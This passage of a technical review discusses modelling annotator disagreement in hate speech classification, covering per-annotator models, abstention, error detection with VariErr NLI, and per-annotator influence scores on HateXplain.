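Davani and colleagues give each annotator a separate output layer on top of a shared network. Gordon and colleagues' "jury learning" adds information about the annotators, such as age and gender, and lets a developer choose the make-up of the jury whose verdict the classifier predicts. The developer still has to decide whose judgement to follow, but the decision is explicit. Both methods need datasets that record who gave each label, which *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) recommends.

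*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) tested how well different models predict individual annotators' hate speech labels. The F1 score was 0.415 for a model trained on majority labels, 0.608 for a model with separate output layers, and 0.725 for a new method that learns from annotators' demographic details.

The ranking favours modelling annotators, but the first two scores are low. About 43% of the test labels are hate speech, so a program that always answered "hate speech" would have an F1 of about 0.60 for that class. Separate output layers barely beat that, probably because most of the 2,315 annotators in the training data had labelled only a few texts. The demographic method clearly does better, but HateXplain doesn't record the details that method needs.

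### Leaving disputed posts to people

A classifier can also abstain and pass a post to a moderator. *Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) trains small models of individual annotators and combines their predictions to estimate how a crowd would vote. The classifier abstains when its own probabilities are far from that estimate. The paper measures accuracy against the share of posts the classifier answers and reports the area under the curve.

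On a test set that included HateXplain, their method scored 0.929, while simply abstaining when the classifier was unsure scored 0.930. The method did better than abstaining on hate speech datasets the classifier hadn't trained on, scoring 0.726 instead of 0.570 on one of them. But the researchers report whichever group of annotators worked best on each of these datasets, which inflates the method's scores. They also merged the hateful and offensive labels, so the experiment doesn't cover the boundary where HateXplain's annotators disagree most.

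Abstaining on disputed posts requires knowing which posts people will dispute, and the text alone only partly predicts this. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026), the best correlations between predicted and actual disagreement were 0.45 for hate speech, 0.39 for offensive language and 0.31 for toxicity. The models tended to underestimate disagreement when annotators chose opposite ends of the scale, where a second opinion would matter most.

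The classifier's own uncertainty is no better at detecting contested comments. When Bisharat and colleagues used it for this, it scored 0.54 on a measure where 0.5 is chance, although Muhumuza and colleagues suggest using low confidence to flag contested posts. Low confidence is still useful for finding likely errors. When the 30% of comments with the lowest confidence were sent to people, the model was 77.0% accurate on the rest. Adding perfect knowledge of the annotators' disagreement raised this only to 77.2%.

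### Separating errors from variation

Asking annotators a second time is a practical way to separate mistakes from differences in judgement, as Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) found in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators labelled 500 natural language inference items and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons given for each item, including their own, without being told who wrote them. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it now rejected their own reason for it.

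By this definition, 129 of the 878 different labels were errors. Without them, the items still had 1.5 labels each on average, so much of the disagreement remained after the labels were reviewed.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested how well automatic methods could find the errors. The table gives each method's AUPRC and the number of errors among the 100 labels it ranked as most suspicious.

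| Ranking | AUPRC | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.15 | 15 |
| Low average probability during training | 0.23 | 24 |
| GPT-4, shown the reasons | 0.31 | 46 |
| Few annotators chose the label | 0.41 | 42 |
| Other annotators rejected the reasons | 0.47 | 47 |

Ranking labels by their average probability during training is similar to ranking them by loss, which finds randomly flipped labels well. Here, ranking by average probability was only slightly better than chance, because a model can fit a label badly either when it is wrong or when it is a valid minority view. Counting how many annotators had chosen the label worked much better and needed no model. Using average probability to break ties in that count raised the AUPRC to 0.50, so the model's fit adds some information beyond the votes.

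For the boomers post, this suggests giving the two "offensive" votes more weight than InfFeed does. The evidence is indirect, though, because the study covered only inference and didn't test influence functions. A current language model might also do better than GPT-4 did. *EVADE* (2025) continues this work by having language models generate and check the reasons.

The same procedure would be a good test of InfFeed. Annotators could label a set of posts, give their reasons and review their labels a month later, while InfFeed revises the original labels. InfFeed is correcting mistakes if it mostly changes labels that the annotators withdraw, but if they stand by the labels it changes, it is replacing labels they still support.

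### Influence on each annotator's label

No published study appears to compute influence separately for each annotator of a subjective task, or against the distribution of their labels. The closest is a simulation by Min and colleagues, which used preference data to estimate how one artificial labeller's choices affected the loss on another's.

The calculation itself would be easy. With cross-entropy, the loss against a set of vote shares is the average of the losses against the individual votes, and gradients average in the same way. So if *q*(c) is the share of annotators who chose class *c*,

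score against the vote shares = Σ q(c) · (score against label c)

Suppose a training post scores −0.3 when we measure the loss on the boomers post against the label offensive, and +0.6 when we measure it against hateful. Against the vote shares, it scores ⅔ × (−0.3) + ⅓ × 0.6 = 0. The usual calculation uses only the majority label, offensive, so this training post would count as helpful. The separate scores show that it helps the model agree with two of the annotators and hurts its agreement with the third.

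The formula also works for training posts, because each annotator's vote contributes its own part of the gradient. Adding up the scores for all of one person's votes would estimate how the classifier would change if those votes counted for less. A developer could use this to find out whether a few prolific annotators determine how the classifier separates offensive posts from hateful ones, then test the answer by retraining without their votes.
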